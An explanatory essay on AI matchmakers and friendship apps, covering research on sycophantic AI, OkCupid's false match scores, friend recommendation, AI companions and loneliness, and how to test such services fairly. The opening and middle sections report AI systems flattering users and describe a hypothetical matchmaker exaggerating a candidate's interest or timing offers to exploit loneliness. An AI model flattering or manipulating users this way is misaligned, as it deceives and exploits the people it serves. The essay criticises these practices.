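Repeated flattery from an AI matchmaker might even make dates less enjoyable. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. Those with a flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. The flattered group felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. A matchmaker this agreeable would compete with the candidates it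 introduces, none of whom will flatter Nora as much.

The difference is small, though, and participants spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, one conversation with a flattering AI made people expect that a confidant would take more effort to understand them. This effect was weaker when the confidant was a romantic partner, and a first date is a different situation from either.

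A company can't rely on its users to reject flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. More people said it understood them best than said it gave the most objective advice.

### OkCupid's false scores

The best-known experiment on real daters tested the match percentage that OkCupid showed its users, which it calculated from both people's answers to questions about things like God, abortion and horror films. The score predicted which pairs would have long conversations. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014), Christian Rudder of OkCupid wrote that the company had wondered whether the score predicted this only because users believed it.

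OkCupid took pairs with a true match score of 30% and told them it was 90%. These pairs sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange at least four messages, OkCupid's threshold for a real conversation. The company then told well-matched pairs that they were badly matched. Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth", though conversations were most likely when pairs were well matched and were told so.

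Some invented figures that fit this pattern show why it matters for anyone who judges a matchmaker by its record.

| Chance that a first message leads to a conversation | Users see a low score | Users see a high score |
|---|---|---|
| True score is low | 10% | 15% |
| True score is high | 15% | 20% |

A company that always shows the true score sees only the 10% and 20% conversation rates. It would conclude that its software can find pairs who are twice as likely to talk, even though half of the difference comes from telling people they are a good match. The same problem applies to Known's written summaries of why two people might be compatible.

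Two people who exchange four messages may never form a relationship. One user commented under Rudder's post that she had talked for two hours to dates who bored her, because the site had rated them above 90% and she hoped things would get better. Her experience suggests that a high score led people to give their dates more time, not that it made them like their dates. Sharabi (2021), in *Exploring How Beliefs About Algorithms Shape (Offline) Success in Online Dating*, surveyed people before and after a first date and found that their belief in the algorithm mattered more than whether it worked. But the study didn't randomly assign those beliefs, and people who trust algorithms may simply be more hopeful.

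Many users were angry about the experiment. Mangalindan (2014) notes in *OKCupid* that it came to light weeks after Facebook revealed that it had altered the news feeds of more than 600,000 people without their explicit consent. Rudder had opened the post by mentioning the complaints about Facebook and telling readers that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any time. Dalton (2014), in *Why OKCupid sending users on bad dates was a good idea*, also defended the company, pointing out that most websites experiment on their users.

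That defence works better for OkCupid's other tests, such as hiding everyone's photos for seven hours, than for this one. A commenter who had run psychology experiments made the same distinction, writing that in the third test the company was "just lying to people". Users had come to the site partly for the score. OkCupid told them the correct figures afterwards, but someone who had ignored a good match because of a false 30% may have lost the chance by then.

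The company could have learned much the same thing honestly. It could have shown some pairs their true score and other pairs no score, and compared how they got on. Or it could have asked for volunteers willing to see some wrong scores for a month.

### When friends would do the same

Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a particular relationship. By that standard, manipulation that is acceptable from Ben could be wrong from a matchmaker, because Nora expects Ben to show her his best side and uses the matchmaker partly to help her see past it. Defenders of a pushy matchmaker can point out that friends and human matchmakers also encourage, exaggerate and pick their moment. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that romantic love often involves a good deal of manipulation and may even require it, but her argument is about lovers rather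 than matchmakers.

A matchmaker might tell every couple they fit, because OkCupid's result suggests that this helps. ASU News' *How dating app algorithms are changing the way people meet* (2026) quotes Liesel Sharabi, who ran the first-date survey, as calling it a "myth that dating app algorithms know the secret to compatibility". A grandmother who says that two people are perfect for each other doesn't know the secret either, but her listeners know that it's her opinion, while "90%" looks like a measurement. Someone who believes the number may also put up with rudeness that would otherwise have ended the evening.

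Honesty solves most of this problem. The matchmaker can tell Nora and Tomas that they both want children and love old films, and that nobody can predict chemistry, so that any hope they arrive with is based on true information.

A matchmaker that overstates a candidate's interest can't make this acceptable by disclosing it. Suppose Idris glances at Nora's profile and accepts the introduction, and the matchmaker tells her that he can't wait to meet her. A notice in the terms of service that the software sometimes exaggerates wouldn't tell her whether it is exaggerating now. If the matchmaker told her that it was, she wouldn't believe the exaggeration. Overstating his interest is also unfair to Idris, who will meet someone who expects him to be smitten.

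Friends sometimes bring two people together by telling each that the other is secretly in love. In *Much Ado About Nothing*, this lie works on Beatrice and Benedick, who end up engaged. Their friends knew them both well and had good reason to think they would suit each other. An AI matchmaker that tells the same lie to thousands of couples doesn't have that knowledge. It is wrong to do so, and a human matchmaker who did it for a fee would be just as wrong.

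Encouraging a discouraged user is often a kindness. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as one extreme and holding back advice that could help as the opposite extreme. If Tomas has agreed to a date and loses his nerve an hour before, a few warm words help him do what he had already decided.

Suppose Nora has had five disappointing first dates through an AI matchmaker and wants to cancel her subscription. If one first date in ten on the service leads to a relationship, 59% of users would have had no luck after five dates, and 35% would have had none after ten. The matchmaker can tell her this, and it may be what she needs to hear. But these figures would mislead her if the matchmaker had data showing that people with her requests succeed only one time in fifty. Reminding her that the company earns money if she stays would help her discount the matchmaker's optimism, but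 it wouldn't make the optimism accurate. If the matchmaker never advises anyone to take the summer off from dating, as a good friend sometimes would, its encouragement is a sales technique.

The last case involves no falsehood. A user has told the AI interviewer that Sunday nights are the hardest, and at eleven on a Sunday night the app offers a date for $15. On the hidden-influence account, the offer is wrong because the company hides the reason for its timing, so the company could fix the problem by explaining that reason. But the user would be just as lonely after reading the explanation, and the offer would still exploit that. The company could test whether loneliness is driving sales by delaying some of these offers until Monday lunchtime. If far fewer people accept the delayed offers, many of the Sunday buyers were probably paying for relief from loneliness that night rather than for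 the date.

A friend who knows about the Sundays might well call at eleven too, but to offer company without charging for it. A matchmaker could use what it knows in the same spirit by asking how the user is and waiting until morning to make its offer.

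## How does introducing friends differ from introducing partners?

A growing number of apps promise to find their users friends, sometimes for a monthly fee, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Apps like Timeleft and 222 promise to introduce you to real-life friends* (2026). These services face some of the same conflicts of interest as dating apps, but two people who become friends are less likely than a new couple to stop using the service or become unavailable to other users.

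### Room for more than one

Most people want one partner at a time but more than one friend. Nora and Lena can't both have Tomas as a partner, but if all three are looking for friends, they can have dinner together, and the two women might like each other as well. Popular people still have limited time, though, so a friend-finding app can't send 500 users to Alex either.

Groundwork Collaborative points out that a dating app can lose two customers with every successful match. Two people who become friends through an app may both stay to meet more people, and may bring others along. The company's revenue and its users' interests therefore conflict less often than in dating. They can still conflict, because someone who has pleasant evenings but never makes a friend may also keep paying.

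Companies that introduce friends can't easily tell customers who enjoy meeting strangers from those who are still looking for a friend. Couples have first dates and sometimes weddings, but friends rarely know which day they became friends, and one may consider the other only an acquaintance. Timeleft, which books restaurant tables for groups of strangers, says on its home page that it brings together 80,000 strangers at 13,000 dinners a month. Neither figure shows how many of them met again. *How Timeleft app fosters real-life connections* (The Week, 2025) gives a first-hand account of a dinner with regulars who had been to several, some of whom were soon making plans on another such app. These regulars may enjoy meeting strangers or may still be looking for a friend, and their bookings would look the same in either case.

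Bumble has a separate friendship app, and every feature is free, according to the App Store page for Bumble's *BFF*. So Bumble can't earn more from BFF subscriptions by keeping users lonely. But Global Dating Insights' *Bumble bets big on friendships with revamped BFF app* reports that Bumble's chief executive told investors in 2025 that friendship was "one of our most exciting long-term growth opportunities". Investors will therefore probably expect BFF to earn money eventually.

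### Meeting in groups

People often make friends in groups, and friendship apps have begun to copy this. Bumble bought Geneva, an app for online communities, for around $17 million in 2024 and used its technology to build the new version of BFF, its friendship app. BFF still matches people one to one, but WeRSM's *Bumble BFF Relaunches With New Focus on Groups and Community Building* describes groups as the app's centrepiece. Tinder, a dating app, also began to offer group hangouts in September 2026 (Holt, 2026, *Tinder now offers group hangouts as an alternative to one-on-one dates*).

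Introducing people in groups makes up for some of the software's weakness at predicting who will get on. If any two strangers have a 10% chance of wanting to be friends, someone who has dinner with five strangers has a 41% chance of finding at least one friend, compared with 10% for someone who has coffee with one. Nobody has to turn anyone down either, because people who don't get on can just not arrange to meet again.

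The same arithmetic applies to bad company. If one stranger in fifty is unpleasant enough to spoil an evening, the risk is 2% when having coffee with one stranger and almost 10% when sharing a table with five.

The software also has to choose people who suit each other as a group. Two candidates might each get on well with Nora but talk over everyone else if they sat together. Timeleft (2025) says it seats people who share a language and are within five to seven years of each other in age, mixes introverts with extroverts and men with women, and uses their answers to a personality test. Timeleft has published no evidence that these rules lead to more friendships than random seating.

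### How social networks recommend friends

Social networks have recommended people to each other for much longer, mostly based on shared contacts. If Nora knows Priya and Priya knows Sam, the software suggests Sam to Nora. If they connect, the three form a triangle, so researchers call this *triadic closure*. Social networks also suggest people who have something in common, such as the same school or employer. People tend to befriend others like themselves even without software, a pattern called *homophily*.

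Both clues help predict whether people will accept a suggestion, so software that maximises accepted suggestions will rely on them. Whether this narrows a person's circle depends on how the software uses the clues. Suppose a town has two groups of 1,000 people, and everyone has 100 friends, 80 of them from their own group.

If the software picks one of Nora's friends at random, and then one of that friend's friends, the chance that the second person belongs to Nora's group is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Her friends' friends are more mixed than her friends, so suggestions chosen this way would broaden her circle.

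Most software would instead rank strangers by how many friends they share with her. On average, she shares about seven friends with a stranger from her own group and three with one from the other group. If friendships are otherwise random, the top of the list comes almost entirely from her own group, which accounts for about 99% of the strangers who share ten or more friends with her. Once she befriends them, she shares even more friends with the rest of her group, so her next list includes even fewer people from the other group.

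*Link recommendations* (2022) simulated networks with a majority and a minority and found that the effect of recommendations on the minority's visibility depended on the algorithm, the size of the minority and how strongly people already favoured their own group.

Someone who has just moved to a city has no shared contacts there, so a friend-finding app has to rely more on similarity. Timeleft's age rule makes conversation easier, but it would keep Nora, who is 34, from sitting beside a retired neighbour whose company she might love. Timeleft could occasionally offer her a table with a wider range of ages.

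### What LinkedIn learned from its recommendations

LinkedIn, the professional network, has run the largest experiments on the effects of changing which people software recommends. Its People You May Know feature combines estimates of how likely a user is to invite someone, how likely that person is to accept and how much the two would interact afterwards. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly assigned users to versions of the feature that led them to form more or fewer close connections. The experiments covered more than 20 million people, who made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. Researchers from LinkedIn, MIT, Harvard and Stanford published the results in *Science* in 2022.

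The study tested a well-known sociological theory about *weak ties*, relationships between people who know each other only slightly. According to the theory, weak ties are especially useful for finding work, because acquaintances hear about openings that close friends don't.

The researchers measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was how many messages the two people exchanged. The other was how much their circles overlapped, which they calculated as

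*M* / (*D*₁ + *D*₂ − *M* − 2),

where *M* is the number of contacts the two people share and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are how many each has in total. Two people with 100 contacts each, ten of them shared, have a tie strength of 10/188, or about 5%.

A connection counted as leading to a job if, when one person joined a company, the other had been working there for at least a year and the two had been connected for at least a year.

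Moderately weak ties led to the most jobs. The chance of a job rose with the number of shared contacts, up to about ten, and then fell. Ties with the fewest messages also led to more jobs than ties with the most. Weak ties helped most in industries that use a lot of software, while in less digital industries strong ties prompted more job applications.

These results offer little guidance on how to introduce friends. An acquaintance can help someone find a job with a single message, but friendship requires repeated contact. The connections that worked best on LinkedIn were between people who hardly spoke to each other, so a friendship app that copied its approach would give its users plenty of acquaintances but no close friends.

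The experiments suggest that companies can be misled when they judge friend recommendations by their own records. When the researchers compared connections without using the random assignment, strong ties appeared to lead to more jobs, but the experiments showed the reverse. A friendship app that finds its happiest users have the most matches could make a similar mistake by concluding that matches make people happy, because cheerful, outgoing people may get more matches anyway.

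### How long it takes to make a friend

In *How to make friends?* (2018), Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher at the University of Kansas, tried to estimate how much time people must spend together before they become friends. In one study, 355 adults who had moved in the past six months answered questions about someone they had met since moving. In the other, 112 new students reported on two people they had just met, and did so again over the following weeks.

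Hall estimated that it takes 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends, 80 to 100 to become friends and more than 200 to become good friends. Hours spent working together counted for less. The students who remained acquaintances rarely spent more than 30 hours together in nine weeks, according to Florida Tech's *331 Time & Close Friendship*.

IFLScience's *Psychology study calculates how long it takes to make new friends* reports that total talking time did not necessarily predict how close the students became. Pairs were more likely to grow close if they joked, had serious conversations or showed each other affection and support. An app can encourage this a little. Timeleft, for example, gives each table questions to start conversation.

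Two people who bore each other won't become friends just by spending fifty hours together. People choose to spend time with those they like, so the hours are partly a result of friendship as well as a cause. Hall also relied on people's own estimates of their time together. But even if his figures are only roughly right, one good evening is a very small part of the time it takes to make a friend.

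### First dinners, repeat dinners and life without the app

Timeleft's *9 best apps to make friends in 2026* cites Hall's 50 hours and argues that apps that get people to meet in person sooner give them an earlier start. That helps only if the same people meet again. A user who goes to a two-and-a-half-hour dinner with five others every week for 20 weeks spends 50 hours at dinner, but only two and a half hours with each person if the other guests are new every time.

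| Who sits with the user | People met | Most time with any one person |
|---|---|---|
| Five new people every week | 100 | 2.5 hours |
| Five new people every four weeks | 25 | 10 hours |
| New people for four weeks, then the five favourites | 20 | 42.5 hours |
| The same five people throughout | 5 | 50 hours |

Always seating the user with new people introduces the most strangers but probably produces the fewest friends. Keeping the same table from the start gives people enough time together, but the user may not like any of them. The third plan lets the user meet different people first and then get to know the ones they liked, provided those people liked them too.

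In Curious Customer's *How to become friends with strangers?*, Timeleft's founder, Maxime Barbier, compares the service to dating apps that "sell you love, but only give you first date". Timeleft now has a feature called Repeat that lets users invite someone they have met to their next event, and another called Connect for staying in touch. But its published scores still measure the evening. After each dinner, people rate the restaurant, the experience and how compatible they felt with the others. A dinner could get top marks even if none of the guests wanted to meet again.

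Repeat dinners are a better target than first dinners, but they aren't enough on their own. If two people each come to 70% of the weekly dinners, they are both there only about half the time. After 20 weeks they have spent about 25 hours together, half of what Hall thinks a casual friendship takes. By then each has paid roughly $120, at the $26 a month Groundwork Collaborative reports, plus the cost of meals. Hall found that people who grew closer doubled or tripled their time together within three weeks. Two people can't do that by meeting only at an official dinner every Wednesday, so they have to start making their own plans.

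A friendship service should therefore aim for each pair of friends to stop needing it to see each other, even if they still use it to meet other people. Nora may go hiking every weekend with two people from her first table and still book another dinner in the hope of meeting a chess player. A company that looked only at repeat bookings might be tempted to make it harder for users to swap phone numbers, which would slow their friendships but keep them booking through the app.

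The company can't see meetings it didn't arrange, and, as in dating, a cancelled subscription doesn't show whether the user left happy. It could ask users every few months whether they had recently arranged to see anyone they first met through the service. Some wouldn't answer and others would exaggerate, but the answers would still be a better guide than the number of dinners the company arranged.

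### When the company also offers an AI friend

An *AI companion* is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. People can talk to it at eleven on a Sunday night, when there are no dinners to attend. A company whose software already interviews people about their lives could easily sell one alongside its introductions.

A company that sold both AI companions and dinners for meeting friends would have a new conflict of interest. Suppose people who pay $20 a month for a companion stay for a year, while people who pay $26 a month for dinners stay for four months. The company earns $240 from each companion user and $104 from each dinner user. Software that maximises revenue would therefore offer a lonely user more conversation with the companion instead of an invitation to dinner. But the companion might also help by encouraging a shy user to go to dinner and suggesting people to sit with. Which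 of these happens depends partly on whether companions replace human contact or support it.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises research in which AI companions relieve loneliness in the moment by making people feel heard. It also describes research in which heavy, emotionally dependent use displaces human contact and worsens loneliness, particularly for people who have little support from others.

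*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on users' loneliness or their relationships with other people, though three weeks may be too short to change anyone's social life. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

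*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at that point spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

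Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact with other people mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. But by their own estimates, it accounts for only about a quarter to a third of that link, and the whole effect is small. They asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so the study can't show whether chatbots took people away from their friends or people with few friends turned to chatbots.

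The evidence on cause and effect is better for ordinary AI assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and people in the two-week group also saw others in person more often. They were still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after the experiment ended. Their mood and general wellbeing did not measurably improve. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which makes the comparison less reliable.

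Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people gave up an AI companion. But some said that without ChatGPT they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas through with colleagues, which suggests that AI can displace human contact even when people don't use it as a friend.

A company that sells both AI companions and dinners would need to know whether people with a companion go to more dinners or fewer. No published trial has tested this combination. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing companions to support human relationships instead of maximising time with the AI, such as by letting them join conversations with friends or family. In a friendship app, the companion could ask Nora whether she wanted to see anyone from last Wednesday's table again, and then help them find a free evening.

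A matchmaker could displace some human contact even without a companion. Before she had the app, Nora might have asked her friends whether they knew anyone she would like. That would have given her a reason to call them, and they might have asked how she was. The app could preserve some of this contact by encouraging her to talk to a friend about an introduction before she accepts it.

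## How could a matchmaker be tested?

Nora's matchmaker might change how it ranks candidates, describes them or talks to her. To find out whether a change helped, someone has to choose an outcome to measure, then compare people who got the new version with similar people who didn't. Both steps are harder for a matchmaker than for most software, because the outcomes that matter come late and users compete for the same candidates.

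### From a tap to a better year

The table lists possible outcomes, from the easiest to measure to the most meaningful.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it misses | How optimising for it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Count who says yes to an introduction | Whether the other person agrees | The software writes flattering descriptions |
| Reply | Count answered first messages | Whether the answer was "no thanks" | The software writes the replies |
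| Long conversation | Count exchanges, as Tinder does with Sparks | Couples who soon swap phone numbers | The app makes it harder to swap numbers |
| First meeting | Ask both people, or check the booking | Whether they enjoyed it | The software talks reluctant people into going |
| Second meeting | Ask both people a few weeks later | Couples who part after the third date | The software favours people who find it hard to say no |
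| Relationship or friendship after a year | Ask everyone, including people who left | Whether it is a happy one | The company favours users who would have found someone anyway |
| Less loneliness, more satisfaction with life | Give the same questionnaire before and after | Why the person feels better | The company recruits people who are about to feel better anyway |

Software that improves one outcome, such as the number of likes sent, can worsen a later one, such as the number of matches. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, simulated this with data from CoupLink, a Japanese dating app on which mostly men send the first like. When the software showed each man the women he was most likely to like, men sent an average of 5.4 likes a day and got 0.04 matches. When it ranked women by the chance of a match, men sent 3.7 likes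 a day but got three times as many matches (0.12).

Counting matches can mislead too, since a woman with ten new matches won't get to know them all. Sekiya and colleagues therefore give less weight to matches with busy people. They assume that someone who gets several matches in a day picks one at random and pursues only that one. If a woman expects *μ* matches a day, each of them then counts as

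(1 − e^(−*μ*)) / *μ*

of a match. For a woman who expects one match every ten days, that is 0.95. For a woman who expects three a day, it is 0.32. In the simulation, a limit of 1.5 expected matches per woman per day produced 21% fewer matches than CoupLink's existing software, but 7% more by this adjusted count. People don't really choose at random, so the adjustment is rough, but it shows how the choice of measure can decide which software looks better.

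A company can't wait a year to judge every small change, so it needs early outcomes, which it should check against later ones. If the changes that raised the number of six-exchange conversations in past experiments also raised the number of couples six months later, the company has a reason to trust the early figure. It should repeat the check now and then, in case the link weakens.

### Asking people how they feel

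Loneliness depends on how people feel about their relationships, so a count of dates can't measure it. *Measuring loneliness* (2018), guidance from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), recommends a scale with three questions. They ask how often people feel they lack companionship, how often they feel left out and how often they feel isolated. The answers "hardly ever or never", "some of the time" and "often" score 1, 2 and 3, so totals run from 3 to 9.

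None of the three questions mentions loneliness, which helps because some people don't like to admit to being lonely. The Health Foundation's *The missing lonely* reports that 13% of people in the UK count as lonely when asked indirect questions like these, compared with 9% when asked direct questions alone. The ONS recommends also asking "How often do you feel lonely?", but only at the end, because its tests gave different results when that question came first.

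The three questions come from the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale. People rate how often each item applies to them, from 1 ("never") to 4 ("often"), according to *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales*. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.82 between scores on the three-item and 20-item scales.

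The short scale works well for comparing large groups, but it may miss changes in one person's life. If Nora used to feel left out every day and now feels left out twice a week, she might answer "often" both times. *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (2025), a report the UK government commissioned from Alma Economics, found no evidence on which scale detects change best, but the researchers and charities it consulted generally thought longer scales were more sensitive to change. A trial could use the 20-item scale to look for change and add the direct question so that researchers can compare the results with national figures.

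Psychologists often measure life satisfaction with the Satisfaction With Life Scale, on which people rate how much they agree with five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal."

The way a company asks about loneliness can affect the answers. ONS found that people want privacy when they answer such questions. They may not feel they have it when the company's own AI voice is asking. ONS also advises against letting anyone answer for somebody else, which should rule out AI assistants as well as relatives. The matchmaker shouldn't see the answers, because they would show it which users are loneliest and therefore easiest to sell to.

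A test needs a comparison group, because even a perfect scale couldn't show what caused a change. People often join a dating service when they feel at their worst, perhaps after a break-up, and many would feel better a year later even without it.

### Why the usual experiment misleads

Technology companies usually test a change with an *A/B test*. They give the new version to a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with the rest. This works for a redesigned sign-up page, because one person's page doesn't affect anybody else. In dating, users in the two groups compete for the same candidates and meet each other, so the new version affects people who don't have it. Researchers call this *interference*.

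Suppose a service in one city has 1,000 women and 400 men, and every man has time for one date a week and already goes on one. The company then develops software that writes more appealing introductions for women.

| Who has the new software | Dates for women with it | Dates for women without it | Total dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 400 of 1,000 women (40%) | 400 |
| Half of the women | 250 of 500 (50%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 400 |
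| All of the women | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | None | 400 |

The A/B test in the second row shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But the women with the new software got their extra dates at the other women's expense, so the gain disappears when everyone has the software.

Interference can also hide a real improvement. In *The pitfalls of A/B testing in social networks*, an article on OkCupid's technology blog, McMenamin imagines a rule that makes half of the users write at least 500 characters about themselves. The other half would enjoy reading these better profiles, so both groups would benefit and the test would show little difference. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes a real case from a social platform. A new sharing strategy clearly raised retention when the researchers randomised whole clusters of connected users, but they couldn't distinguish the gain from noise when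 they randomised individuals.

The errors can be large. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, 2020) describes a test of Airbnb fees that was run in two ways, once with individual listings and once with clusters of similar ones. Interference accounted for about a third of the effect found in the individual test. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites an auction experiment whose result was wrong by a factor of two. Neither example involved a dating service, so these figures don't show how large the error would be for one.

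### Better experiments

One remedy is to randomise the scarcer side of the market. In the example above, the company could give the new introductions to a random half of the men instead of a random half of the women. Every man would still have one date a week, so the test would correctly show no gain. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) proves that this choice generally reduces the bias in very unbalanced markets. It also finds that the results needn't be less precise, even though the scarcer side has fewer people. The paper's model assumes that bookings are always accepted, as with hotel rooms. Men and women can turn each other down, so the result is only a guide for dating.

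The company could instead randomise whole cities, so that people with the new version mostly meet others who have it. But people also date across city boundaries, since someone in the centre may date people from the suburbs, who date people from the next town. McMenamin used the messages between places in the United States and Canada to draw regions with as few conversations as possible crossing their boundaries. The best map had 36 regions, and about 95% of all messages, likes and profile views were between people in the same region.

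Sekiya and colleagues tested CoupLink's new limit on matches for two weeks in January 2026. The app used the limit in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and kept the old software in Kansai and Tokai, and the researchers compared how results changed in the two areas. People on the receiving side, mostly women, got about 0.26 more likes a day, so a company that counted only likes would have considered the new software a success. But the number of matches didn't clearly change, and messaging stayed flat or fell slightly.

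The most sought-after 0.1% of recipients explain part of this. Before the test, they received 4.6% of all recommendations in Kanto, but their matches were only a third as likely as other people's to lead to an exchange of messages. When the researchers left this group out, the adjusted number of matches rose, but messaging still didn't. The study compared only two regions and didn't choose between them at random, so something else that happened in Tokyo that fortnight could have affected the results.

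Companies sometimes switch an entire market between two versions, perhaps every few hours, and compare the periods. These *switchback* tests suit taxi apps, where a ride soon ends, but work poorly for matchmakers. If Nora meets Tomas under version A and moves in with him during the third week of version B, it is unclear which version led to the move. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) rejects short switchbacks even for outcomes that take only days to appear. *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) points out that switchbacks are also impractical when a change affects the interface a lot, and Nora would notice if her AI interviewer kept disappearing and returning.

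When a service gives each person one introduction at a time, researchers can compare two sets of pairings directly. Suppose the old software would pair Nora with Idris and Lena with Tomas, and the new software would swap the men. The researchers can't choose at random for each woman separately, because both might get Idris. *Experimental Design for Matching* (Wang, 2026) shows that the pairs on which two plans disagree always form separate chains or loops, like this loop of four people. The researchers go along each chain or loop and randomly decide whether to make each pair, skipping any pair in which someone already has a partner. In a long chain, the best chance of making an available pair is about 41%, which is below half because every pair they make rules out the next one.

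### Randomising an offer or a message

Researchers can't force people to use a matchmaker, but they can encourage a randomly chosen group to use it. A service with a waiting list, such as Overtone, could hold a lottery and offer the winners three free months. Suppose 40% of the winners use the service, while 10% of the others pay to use it. Six months later, 6.5% of the winners and 5% of the others are in a new relationship. The offer raised use by 30 percentage points and the share of people in a new relationship by 1.5 points. If the offer affected relationships only by getting people to use the service, using it raised the chance of a new relationship by 1.5/0.30, or 5 percentage points, among people who used it because of the offer.

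This doesn't remove interference. If the winners are a small share of a city's single people, they hardly affect anyone else's chances, but the result won't show what would happen if everyone used the service. The company could make the offer to 10% of people in some cities and 80% in others. If people without an offer did worse in the 80% cities, the winners there were probably taking partners from them.

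Yu (2018), in *Search, Selectivity, and Market Thickness in Two-Sided Markets*, used a similar idea on a large dating app to study how people behave when they have more potential partners or more rivals. Yu couldn't randomise how many men and women were in an area, so he randomised what users believed about those numbers. When users opened the app, a message told them that there were at least a certain number of men and a certain number of women nearby. Both figures were based on the number of men who had recently used the app in the area. Yu multiplied that number by one random factor between 0.75 and 1.25 to get the figure for men, and by another to get the figure for women. Over three weeks, 84,589 users in 292 areas of two neighbouring countries saw these messages.

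In the most populous areas, people who believed they had 50% more potential partners became about 3% less likely to like the least popular profiles and 3% more likely to like the most popular ones. In an average area, this belief led to 2% fewer matches, because the popular people they preferred often didn't like them back. People who believed they had 50% more rivals became less picky and got 3% more matches.

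The experiment randomised messages for each user, so it showed how individuals react but not what happens across a whole town. If more women join, men have more choice but women have more rivals, and each side responds to the other. Yu estimated the combined effect with a mathematical model. In simulated small markets, adding 25% more people of both sexes reduced men's matches by 12% and women's by 18%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that users believed what the app told them.

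Many of the messages were also false. Telling people that at least 1,250 men are nearby is a lie if there are 1,000. This lie was milder than OkCupid's false match scores, but a company could study encouragement honestly by randomly choosing which users get a free month or see a true statement.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose 5% of users find a relationship within six months, and a company hopes that new software will raise this to 6%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (the test's *power*) and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there isn't one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of people they need in each group is about

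(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.05 and 0.06, the formula gives about 8,150 people per group, or 16,300 in all.

That is enough only if the researchers can randomise individuals. If they have to randomise whole cities, the sample must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of users per city and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of people in the same city. People in the same city share its rents, bars and ratio of men to women, so their outcomes are slightly alike, and 2,000 users in one city provide less information than 2,000 from all over the country. The table assumes 2,000 users per city.

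| Correlation within a city | Typical difference between a city's rate and the average | People per group | Cities per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.7 percentage points | 24,400 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 percentage points | 171,000 | 86 |

A correlation of only 0.001 triples the sample needed. With a correlation of 0.01, each group would need at least 82 cities no matter how many users each city had, so OkCupid's 36 regions would be far too few. A company should therefore use its past records to estimate how much cities differ before it starts a test.

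At Amata's rate of about 2,000 first dates a month, reaching the 48,800 people required in the first row would take about a year if nobody went on more than one date, and longer otherwise. Those people would also have to be spread across 26 cities. A small company will probably have to measure an earlier outcome, such as second meetings, or run a joint trial with other companies. A trial that only encourages people to use the matchmaker needs even more participants. If the offer raises use by only 30 percentage points, the measured effect shrinks to less than a third of its full size, and the trial needs about eleven times as many people.

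Loneliness is easier to study because everyone has a score, while only a few people start a relationship. With 13 cities per group and a correlation of 0.001, the trial could detect a difference in loneliness of about 0.04 standard deviations. That is less than half the effect researchers found when they paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks.

### Checks from outside the company

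Outsiders can learn something without the company's help by opening two accounts that differ in only one respect and comparing what each one gets. For example, to investigate whether an app shadowbans people who cancel their subscriptions, an auditor could create 50 pairs of similar profiles, subscribe with all of them, and then cancel one subscription in each pair. A separate set of accounts would record how often each profile appeared in their feeds. If the cancelled profiles began to appear much less often than the subscribed ones, the company would need to explain why.

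But real people would see these fake profiles, and some would like them and hope for a reply. It is kinder to recruit real users who are willing to share what their apps show them, and to ask a random half to cancel. Either method can show that a profile has disappeared from feeds, but not that its owner would have been a good match for anyone.

To test a matchmaker, researchers need the company's records. The most useful ones show what the software predicted before each introduction, which other candidates it considered, what information it gave each person about the other, and what happened next. Researchers should also ask for the results of the company's past experiments.

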